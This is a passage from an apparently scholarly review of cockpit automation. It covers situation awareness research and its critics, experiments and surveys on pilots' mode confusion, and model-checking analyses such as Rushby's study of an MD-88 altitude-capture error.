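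In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Full automation did more harm than conditions that left people some control. Participants under full automation perceived the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Inattention would have affected perception too, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working something out to watching a machine do it.

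This fits the cockpit cases in which a crew read a mode label but missed its implications. The task was much simpler than flying, though, and airline pilots have years of training that the participants did not have with their expert system.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work between human and computer more finely. Thirty participants performed a control task at ten levels of automation. Each level assigned four jobs to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out.

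| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In normal operation, participants did better when the computer carried out actions for them, but worse when it helped them generate options. After a failure, participants who had been able to queue tasks far in advance for the computer were the slowest to recover. So the kind of automation that helped most in normal operation could also leave people least prepared to take over. A flight management system is somewhat like those queues, because pilots enter a route and the computer flies it later.

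Endsley saw this problem in the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. Controllers had offered the crew of the Boeing 757 a different runway at short notice. The pilots wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified as R, so they entered R in the flight management system. The system's database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, spent several more trying to understand what had happened, then turned back towards their course while still descending. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

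The pilots knew their altitude, but Endsley found no sign that they knew how close the ground was. Their map clearly showed the route they had programmed, which was the wrong one, but it did not show terrain. To check the route, they would have had to compare the map with paper charts that used different names for some of the same points, when they were already very busy.

### The objection that the explanation is circular

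The engineering psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could easily use situation awareness in circular explanations. An investigator might infer that a crew had lost situation awareness from the fact that they flew into a mountain, then cite that loss as the cause, which would only restate the crash without explaining it. Billings agreed in the commentary for Garland and Endsley. He called situation awareness an abstraction that could help researchers define a problem, but he thought they could not measure it and should not use it to explain an error.

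Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and called situation awareness a folk model, along with terms such as "complacency". They argued that such terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking a problem down into parts that researchers can study. They also thought no result could prove the model wrong. In later papers Dekker concentrated on hindsight. An investigator knows about the mountain, sees that the crew didn't, and calls the difference a loss of situation awareness. Dekker argued that the crew never had that knowledge to lose, and that their own understanding made sense given the information they had. He also warned that the phrase can become an accusation against people who were doing their jobs in difficult conditions.

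Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, and Endsley in 2015. They mainly argued that situation awareness has a ground truth. For example, a researcher can ask a pilot whether the vertical mode is open descent and compare the answer with the actual mode. The researcher can do this in the middle of a simulated flight, before anyone knows how it will end.

That is a good answer to Flach for experiments, because the score does not depend on the outcome. It doesn't help with accident reports, because a real flight such as Flight 965 can't be frozen to question its crew. Endsley's figure of 88 percent has the weakness Flach described. Her account of Cali is more useful, but the useful parts are the two meanings of R, the map without terrain and the inconsistent names, all of which an investigator could report without using the term "situation awareness".

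The reply also addresses only part of Dekker's criticism. Researchers who write probe questions decide in advance which facts matter, so they do not judge participants by hindsight, but they still compare what participants know with someone else's idea of what they should know.

### Whether awareness predicts performance

Dekker and Hollnagel's claim that nothing could prove the model wrong can be tested. If situation awareness matters, people who score higher on it should generally perform better. Endsley reported strong support for this in her 2021 paper, with average correlations between score and performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

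In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how Endsley had calculated the average correlations between situation awareness and performance. She had included only correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, on the grounds that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. The typical study had 24 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant in a one-sided test, so her method excluded anything weaker.

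Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that a study of 24 people would detect a true correlation of 0.29 about 41 percent of the time. If a paper reports *k* independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is:

1 − (1 − 0.41)^*k*

The chance of at least one significant correlation, which is enough for full marks, is 79 percent for a paper with three correlations and more than 99 percent for a paper with ten. If there were no relationship, a paper with ten would still have a 40 percent chance of full marks at the usual 5 percent threshold.

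Bakdash and colleagues then reanalyzed 38 of the papers and included all 241 reported correlations. The average fell to 0.29. Ten of the papers also treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people, which makes their results hard to interpret in either analysis.

A larger meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and found an average of 0.26, with individual results plausibly ranging from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association with task performance.

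The evidence supports Endsley's claim that situation awareness is related to performance, but the relationship is weak, as her critics argued. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance, so designers cannot assume that a display which raises awareness scores will also improve flying by a useful amount. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection about method is also fair, because no result can count against the theory if a researcher treats every weak correlation as irrelevant. Including all the results made it possible for the theory to fail, but the predicted relationship still appeared.

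The true correlation between awareness and performance might be stronger than 0.26, partly because imperfect measures weaken a correlation. If the awareness and performance measures each had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as 0.26. Routine flying is also a weak test, because a pilot who is wrong about the mode can perform perfectly until the mode makes a difference. The Bangalore crew's misunderstanding would have mattered much less at 10,000 feet. But nobody has shown that these effects explain the low average, and the wide range suggests that the correlation depends heavily on the task and the measure.

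### Disagreements about what the term covers

Some of the dispute is about definitions, and more experiments, including ones that question individual pilots, would not settle it. In Endsley's model, awareness is in a person's head. Others, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, place it in the whole system of people, displays and procedures. On that view, a crew can function well even if neither pilot knows everything, as long as the right information reaches the right person in time.

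The choice of definition affects what researchers measure. Under a simple definition, two pilots who believe the same thing have high shared awareness, but Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in their account of team models that the shared belief can be false. Measuring larger groups is harder still. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed techniques for military command and control, where many people work in different places, and found none that was yet valid and reliable. The 2026 review identified 38 measurement tools but few for whole systems.

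Even for a single pilot, a SAGAT score is only as informative as its questions. Researchers often don't publish the questions, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommended that they always do. The choice of questions especially matters in studying mode confusion. If researchers ask only which mode is active, a pilot who can read "open descent" from the annunciator gets full marks, even if the pilot wrongly expects the engines to hold the airspeed.

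## Experiments and surveys on what pilots know about their automation, 1992 to the present

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated Boeing 737-300 flight to find out whether they knew which mode was active and what it would do next. Fourteen had airline experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish training on the 737-300.

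Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems that other pilots had described. In a survey published in 1992, they sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them. Pilots reported the most problems, about 60, with vertical navigation (VNAV). One crew had leveled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but had left the old cruise altitude in the flight management system. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why and started down, the aircraft was so far above its planned path that the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it.

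Each pilot flew a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a trainer that did not move. An instructor sat in the other seat and acted as both the pilot monitoring and the controller, while an observer behind them took notes and introduced failures. Sarter and Woods asked their questions in quiet moments, with the simulator running and the displays visible, whereas researchers using SAGAT freeze the simulator. Some events happened in the simulator. For others, the pilots only had to describe what they would do.

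Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on questions about what the automation would do next.

| Task or question | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle, unprompted, when aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main annunciations during the takeoff roll | 5 |
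| Say at what altitude go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |
| Explain how the aircraft holds its speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 |
| Say where a VNAV path descent ends | 12 |

### An aborted takeoff at 40 knots

The 737's autothrottle behaves differently on the runway depending on the aircraft's speed:

1. The pilot moves the thrust levers partway forward by hand and presses the takeoff button. The annunciator shows N1, the name for the speed of the engine's fan, and the autothrottle pushes the levers to takeoff thrust.
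2. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD. The autothrottle stops driving the levers, which stay where they are unless the pilot moves them.

If a pilot rejects a takeoff at 40 knots and pulls the thrust levers back without first disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again during braking because it is still set to reach takeoff thrust. At 100 knots, the levers will stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who has only practiced rejecting takeoffs at higher speeds could fail to disconnect the autothrottle every time and never discover the mistake.

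Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back, selecting reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly, three of the 16 realized they had missed a step. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who had answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

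The result of 16 out of 20 has a 95 percent exact confidence interval of 56 to 94 percent, and the pilots were volunteers. They also described the procedure instead of carrying it out. In a real aborted takeoff, a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and resist. But the researchers made the task easier in one respect by stressing the speed of 40 knots, which was the clue that mattered.

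Five pilots expected to see both N1 and THR HOLD during the takeoff roll, twelve named one of the two, and three named neither. This matters beyond aborted takeoffs because a pilot who doesn't expect a label has little reason to notice when it is missing.

### Leaving approach mode and losing the glideslope

Several pilots in the survey had been unable to leave approach mode. One crew was following both landing beams when a controller told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither would engage, and they finally switched all the automation off.

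Once a 737-300 had captured the localizer and glide slope, the pilot could leave approach mode in three ways: press the go-around buttons, turn off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retune the first navigation radio. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator knew all three methods, and another three knew two. Seven knew none, and seven gave at least one that worked and at least one that didn't. In their discussion, Sarter and Woods count 14 pilots who suggested an ineffective method, which seems to combine the last two groups.

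The most common wrong answer, given by six pilots, was to press the approach button a second time. Others would have selected a different vertical or lateral mode, or turned off the autopilot but left the flight directors on. These guesses are sensible because they work in many other modes. A pilot who knows one working method can manage by trying it first, but there may be no time for a second attempt if the controller has ordered the turn to avoid a collision. The China Airlines crew at Nagoya had a similar problem with go-around mode in 1994.

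On final approach, at about 3,000 feet, the observer made the glideslope signal fail. The glideslope pointer and the flight director bars disappeared from the attitude display, and the aircraft continued down at its existing rate. The only warning flag appeared on the standby attitude indicator. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the symbols had been. At 700 feet per minute, an aircraft would descend 3,000 feet in a little over four minutes, so several minutes would be most of the remaining approach.

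Sarter and Woods did not time these delays, so the typical delay is unknown. They concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to tell pilots that something has failed. The Eastern Air Lines crew over the Everglades faced the same kind of signal in 1972, when the ALT label went out.

### Knowledge that pilots have but do not use

Three of the pilots who forgot the autothrottle could explain its takeoff logic afterwards. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but does not apply when needed. Sarter and Woods had seen it earlier while watching ten crews learn to fly the 737-300. A trainee might correctly describe what the autothrottle did during takeoff and climb but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew aborted the takeoff.

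A written exam would not reveal this weakness, because pilots can see from the question which facts are relevant. Sarter and Woods thought training should teach each fact together with the situations in which pilots need it. The courses they observed mostly taught what they called "recipes", sequences of steps for standard tasks. Pilots learned these quickly, but they had trouble when a situation did not match a recipe.

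But inert knowledge accounts for only three of the 16 omissions. The other 13 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle worked during takeoff, and many had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said.

In the earlier survey, 51 percent of pilots with less than 1,200 hours of line experience agreed that there were modes and features they still did not understand, compared with 25 percent of those with more. Pilots may gradually fill these gaps, and experienced pilots did better on some tasks in the simulator. For example, nine of the 14 experienced pilots, but none of the six new ones, knew that if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system reverts to another mode to protect the airspeed. But Sarter and Woods found major differences on only three tasks. They suspected that pilots grow confident partly because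 they stick to a few familiar modes and seldom meet the situations that would expose what they don't know.

The same two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation with Airbus A320 pilots to see how newer automation affected these problems. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more situations in which a crew might intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers suggested that the A320's systems acted more independently and affected one another more.

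They had anticipated such omissions in their 1993 report. On a simple device, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user presses a button. An autopilot can change modes by itself, so a confused crew can get into trouble by doing nothing. The A320 and 737 results do not show which aircraft was safer, because the pilots took different tests.

### Where pilots look

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the annunciator, or may have looked without understanding it. To separate these possibilities, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of Boeing 747-400 pilots and published the results in 2007. Mumaw described the design in *What's it doing now?*, a 2000 talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter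 acting as the second pilot.

The researchers planted problems during the flight. Controllers changed the runway, which deleted the takeoff speeds from the computer, and later directed the aircraft off its programmed route. The annunciator displayed a false label three times. Near the end, the glideslope and its pointer vanished, as in the 737 experiment. After landing, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

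Pilots watched basic information such as airspeed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. The false labels tested whether pilots read the annunciator, but the results are hard to interpret because the aircraft's behavior did not change with the labels. A real mode change usually gives pilots other clues, so they would probably miss real changes less often than they missed the false labels.

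The researchers got better evidence by putting the 747 in the wrong mode during cruise. They used VNAV ALT, which holds the altitude, instead of VNAV PTH, which follows the computed path and starts the planned descent at the right point. In level cruise, only the label distinguishes the two modes. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots restored VNAV PTH in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it. Many were then surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

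These results suggest that better scanning would have a limited effect. If the four successful pilots all looked at the label, then four of the 13 who looked, or about 31 percent, acted on it. If the seven who never looked had also looked and acted at the same rate, only about two more would have corrected the mode. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but in this event lack of understanding seems to have mattered at least as much as not looking.

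### Whether neglecting the annunciator does any harm

Another eye-tracking experiment, published by Björklund and colleagues in 2006, had less worrying results. Their crews also relied little on the annunciator, but they kept track of the autopilot in other ways, with no evident harm to their flight paths.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) summarizes Peter Polson and Denis Javaux's 2001 explanation of why pilots skip the mode annunciator. When a pilot selects a climb, the thrust readings rise, the throttles may move and other symbols on the display change. Pilots learn what this combination looks and feels like for each mode, so they can usually tell that a mode has engaged without reading its label on the annunciator. On this account, pilots who skip the label are seldom breaking the rules on purpose, but do so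 because it adds little to what they already know.

The experiments all show that pilots rarely read the annunciator, but their results differ on how much this matters. The VNAV ALT event helps explain why. Other clues are enough when the mode is apparent from what the aircraft is doing, but not when two modes produce the same behavior for a while and then diverge. A 747 in VNAV ALT flies level for the whole cruise, as it should, and shows no sign of trouble until it reaches the point of descent. The idling engines at Bangalore were a more dangerous example, since reduced thrust is also normal in a descent.

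Björklund and colleagues' result is good evidence that not every missed glance at the label is dangerous. It can't show that habitually missing these glances is safe, because a few simulated flights are unlikely to include the rare occasions when only the label reveals a problem. Researchers who deliberately created such occasions found that many pilots missed them.

### Why looking is not knowing

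Mumaw and Billman describe several ways a pilot can look at a display without paying attention to it. Pilots can daydream while their eyes rest on an instrument, or face a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. They can also miss something they are looking at because they are concentrating on something else. In one psychology experiment, people following part of the action in a video often failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walking through the scene. Almost half could miss an unexpected event of this kind.

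An eye tracker can also miss something the pilot noticed, because a pilot can see from the corner of the eye that the airspeed is changing quickly without looking directly at it.

Mumaw and Billman still consider eye tracking useful, but recommend combining it with other evidence. The best additional evidence is usually what the pilot does. A pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent very probably saw the label and understood it. What pilots say to each other can also show what they have noticed, and questions about how each mode works can show whether they could interpret it. The 747-400 researchers combined eye tracking, behavior and a knowledge test, so their study can distinguish pilots who didn't look from pilots who didn't understand.

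### Two pilots watching the same things

One pilot flies an airliner while the other monitors, partly so that each can catch what the other misses. That works best if the two pay attention to different things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines. Each pilot took both roles, with the autopilot on and with it off, during simulated arrivals at London Heathrow. Jarvis compared how long they looked at the navigation display and at the attitude display, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. The times are averages over 375 seconds of flight.

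| Pilot and display | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, attitude | 213 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, attitude | 58 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Pilot flying, navigation | 18 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Pilot monitoring, navigation | 36 seconds | 50 seconds |

When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display much less and the navigation display more. The pilot monitoring shifted attention in the same direction instead of compensating. Jarvis called this parallel monitoring and suggested that in some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring, both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking in the same places.

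Jarvis explained the pattern with a model in which people look at something more if it stands out, if they expect new information there and if that information is valuable to them, and less if looking takes effort. With the autopilot on, the attitude display seldom shows anything unexpected, so pilots gradually learn to look elsewhere. Jarvis therefore considered it unrealistic for regulators to tell pilots to watch their instruments just as they would when flying by hand.

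The figures are totals, so they do not show whether the pilots looked at the same display at the same moment. If their glances were independent, at least one pilot would have been looking at the attitude display about 22 percent of the time with the autopilot on. Jarvis also did not report separate figures for the mode annunciator, but the model applies to it easily because its labels are small and usually show what the pilot expects.

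The second pilot would be a less effective check on modes if both pilots had the same habits. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of annunciator changes. If each pilot misses 35 percent and the misses are independent, both pilots will miss about 12 percent of changes. If they always miss the same changes, the crew will miss 35 percent, as many as one pilot alone. The actual rate is probably between the two.

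Researchers still know little about what makes a good visual scanning pattern, for one pilot or for two. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed the evidence for the FAA and held three focus groups with 12 aviation professionals. Sarter found that existing guidance mostly describes the result pilots should achieve, without explaining how to achieve it.

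### How often automation surprises occur

Simulator studies show how pilots handle problems that researchers have planted, but not how often such problems arise in service. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights, since the pilots typically made 28 flights a month. They also estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Less than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

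De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to compare two explanations. In the first, pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. In the second, pilots are always trying to make sense of what they see, and are surprised when it no longer fits their understanding. They argued that the answers favored the second. Of the 180 pilots who recalled a surprise, 59 percent said it had not reduced their trust in the automation. Most had discovered it themselves, without an alarm or a colleague, and the pilots blamed excessive trust less often than other causes.

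The evidence about what causes these surprises is weaker than it looks. Pilots could choose several causes, and 63 percent of the 180 chose "system malfunction". Because aircraft systems are very reliable, De Boer and Dekker inferred that these pilots had misunderstood a working system. But surprises are also rare, so malfunctions would have to surprise a pilot only about once in 180 flights to account for 63 percent of them. That rate is not obviously implausible if minor faults count.

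The percentages also seem to have different bases. Pilots cited excessive trust 38 times, which De Boer and Dekker give as 12 percent. That is its share of all 315 causes chosen; its share of the 180 surprises is 21 percent. They give 19 percent for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. If that is a share of surprises, as the 63 percent must be, pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

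In Brazil, Albano and colleagues asked pilots specifically about mode confusion and found a similar frequency. The 145 pilots who answered in 2021 averaged 2.01 cases in their last year of flying, plus or minus 0.40 at 95 percent confidence, and a third reported none. The modes that most often confused or surprised them were three varieties of VNAV, including VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT from the 747 experiment. They considered approaches, go-arounds and descents the riskiest phases. Most cases had no effect on the flight, but 40 pilots reported having to correct the vertical path and 12 reported an unstable approach or a go-around.

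The Brazilian average is approximate, despite its decimals. Pilots chose from ranges such as "1–3" and "4–6", and the midpoints of those ranges reproduce the average. One pilot reported more than 20 cases in the year but said that confusion happened rarely. Since 81 percent of the pilots flew the Boeing 737, the survey can't show whether Boeing pilots are confused more often than Airbus pilots.

### What pilots leave out when they report surprises

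The Dutch and Brazilian surveys both relied on volunteers to recall their own surprises. Pilots who have had a memorable surprise may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would make the averages too high, but any surprises that pilots forgot would make the averages too low.

Pilots' answers about who noticed the problem show that self-reports can be misleading. In the Dutch survey, 89 percent of pilots said they had noticed it themselves and 5 percent said a colleague had. In Brazil, the figures were 81 and 17 percent. But when one pilot in a two-person crew notices a problem first, the other should report that a colleague noticed it. Across all pilots, the two answers should therefore be about equally common, unless both pilots usually notice at the same moment. The large difference suggests that pilots tend to remember the surprises they caught or to give themselves the credit.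 The difference also weakens de Boer and Dekker's argument from self-discovery.

Surveys also miss confusion that nobody discovers, and there may be a lot of it. A short climb and approach can involve six mode changes. If a pilot misses a third of them, that is two per flight, or more than 600 a year at the Dutch pilots' rate of flying, compared with about three surprises. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different pilots and aircraft, but it fits what Björklund and colleagues found, since nearly all of those missed changes must pass without consequences the pilot notices. Some of these pilots will have known the mode anyway from the aircraft's behavior, and others will have been wrong about it without finding out.

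## Finding mode confusion by comparing models of the machine and the pilot, 1995 to 2010

Simulator studies and surveys reveal mode confusion only when a pilot experiences it. In the mid-1990s, researchers began looking for it by analysis instead. They wrote down the rules the automation follows and the rules a pilot might believe it follows, then searched for a sequence of events for which the two sets of rules give different results.

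### States, transitions and model checking

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the transitions between them. A state records everything about the system that matters for the model's purpose, and a transition specifies which state follows a given event. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu illustrate this with a light and two switches. Each switch can be up or down, which gives four states, and flipping a switch is a transition. The light is on in the two states where exactly one switch is up.

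Autopilots suit this kind of description because so much of their software deals with modes, buttons and yes-or-no conditions. According to Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, logical statements make up more than 80 percent of the code in modern automatic flight control systems. Researchers can write a pilot's mental model in the same form, usually with fewer states. The simpler model can still be adequate, since pilots don't need to know every step the software takes. Mode confusion becomes possible when a sequence of events leaves the two models in states that differ on something the pilot needs to know.

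Model checking is an automated way to look for such a point. A program starts from the initial state, tries every possible event, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. In every state it tests a condition that should always hold. If the condition fails, the program prints the sequence of events that led there, called a counterexample. A model checker covers every sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a flight simulation follows one at a time.

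### Six design features that can cause confusion

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues began with a checklist instead of a search. In 1997 they published six software design features that can lead to mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them by name. Airline cockpits have examples of all six.

| Design feature | Cockpit example |
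|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One A320 window showed 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and 3,300 feet per minute as "-33" |
| Inconsistent behavior | Pushing hard on an A310's control column disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but not below that height in go-around mode |
| Indirect mode change | Another aircraft's wake switched a Boeing 737 from heading select to control wheel steering |
| Limit on the operator's authority | A 737-300 that had captured both landing beams ignored the altitude hold and heading select buttons |
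| Unintended side effect | Entering a new runway in a Boeing 747's computer deleted the takeoff speeds |
| Lack of feedback | The flight director on Delta's DC-9 had no panel to display its mode |

The list drew on Sarter and Woods's research with pilots. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate instruction while the pilot's mental model had gaps and the displays gave weak feedback.

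Rodriguez, Leveson and colleagues looked for the six features in a model of a flight management system. They based the model on the pilot's guide for the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 but made up many details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In the model, the aircraft checks its speed 750 feet above an altitude where a speed limit begins. If it is too fast, it stops descending by itself, slows to three knots below the limit and then resumes the descent. A message about the speed limit appears on the computer's screen, but the flight mode annunciator does not change. The researchers suggested alerting the pilot when the descent stops and restarts.

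They also found an inconsistency between two similar messages. "ADD DRAG" required the pilot to extend the speed brakes, but "REDUCE DRAG" required no action because the computer would add thrust if the aircraft kept slowing down.

A checklist of this kind shows designers where to look, but it can't separate harmful features from harmless ones. Altitude capture, for example, changes the mode indirectly on every flight but rarely troubles a pilot who expects it. Leveson's group came to the same conclusion after studying an altitude error on the MD-88. To identify such errors, they also needed a simple model of what the pilot thought the software did.

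### "Oops, it didn't arm"

That altitude error came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA's Ames Research Center described it in his 1995 paper "Oops, it didn't arm". Palmer had also worked on *Altitude deviations*, which used ten pilot reports to examine how a cockpit crew and its equipment normally catch their own errors and why they sometimes fail to. The computer scientist John Rushby retold the MD-88 case in detail in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002).

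The crew had abandoned a landing and leveled off at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the mode control panel, which armed altitude capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the IAS (indicated airspeed) button to climb at a constant airspeed instead, and altitude capture stayed armed.

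Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically switched to altitude capture mode to begin leveling off. Because the capture was now under way, it was no longer armed, and the annunciator's armed field went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with no altitude capture armed to stop the climb.

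As the aircraft passed through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The captain then pressed altitude hold and switched off the autothrottle, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeated "altitude".

The captain's explanation was wrong. The capture had armed correctly, but turning the wheel then canceled it. MD-80 pilots had much the same problem when that type was new. Better scanning could not have prevented the captain's action, since nobody can read a new label and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second, but it might have helped afterwards. The armed field stayed blank while the aircraft climbed the remaining 900 feet or so, which takes roughly 14 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute.

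Rushby represented the case as two state machines, which needed only two facts about the autopilot (its vertical mode and whether capture was armed) and one about the pilot (whether the pilot expected a level-off). The pilot in this model believes that arming capture sets a limit on the climb, which stays in place until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it.

| Event | What changes in the autopilot | What changes in the pilot's model |
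|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture becomes armed, or disarmed if it was armed | Pilot expects a level-off, or stops expecting one |
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | The vertical mode changes to the one selected | Nothing |
| Aircraft gets near the selected altitude | If capture is armed, the mode becomes altitude capture and capture disarms | Nothing |
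| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If a capture is armed or under way, the mode becomes altitude hold and capture disarms | Pilot stops expecting a level-off, because it has happened |

The autopilot will level off if capture is armed or if it is already in altitude capture mode. The pilot's model is therefore correct as long as this condition holds:

pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed OR the mode is altitude capture)

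The events of the simulated flight keep the two sides equal until the last step.

| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 2,100 feet | Altitude hold | No | No | No |
| Captain sets 5,000 feet | Altitude hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captain selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captain selects airspeed | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
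| Aircraft gets near 5,000 feet | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

### Rushby's automated search

Rushby entered these rules in Murφ, a search program from Stanford University. Murφ found a counterexample in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer. In it, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot then selects vertical speed. This sequence is shorter than the simulator sequence because the airspeed mode did not affect the result.

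Leveson and Palmer had already studied the same logic by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot reached altitude hold. When Rushby made that change and repeated the search, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot armed capture and then selected altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals.

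Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture instead of canceling it, and the next search found another disagreement. A pilot who pressed the capture button during altitude capture would expect this to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, Murφ found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

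The last change worked partly because it also changed the model of the pilot. Rushby's program used a single rule for the button in both the autopilot's model and the pilot's, so disabling the button during altitude capture also stopped the modeled pilot from expecting any effect. A real pilot would have to know that the button does nothing in altitude capture, a mode that the pilot's model was supposed to leave out. Ignoring a pilot's command can itself cause confusion, as it did for the 737-300 crews who could not leave approach mode.

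Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was armed could flip at any moment. The redesigned system had a light that showed whether it was armed. Because the modeled pilot looked at the light before every action, the pilot's belief was correct after each one. This result depends on pilots looking, and the simulator experiments showed that they often don't.

The forgetful-pilot test also required the two machines to agree only after the pilot acted. In February 2007, according to a report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a DC-9 first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold into a climb. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew noticed only when an alert sounded 250 feet above their assigned altitude. A test that checks beliefs only after deliberate actions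 would miss this kind of error, because no one meant to change the mode.

Rushby did not know whether the rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot and presented the exercise as a demonstration. The demonstration was convincing because the search found a known problem and then found others in the repairs. Rushby claimed only that the method could find potential surprises, not that it could prove a design had none.

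### Whether a display and a manual tell the pilot enough

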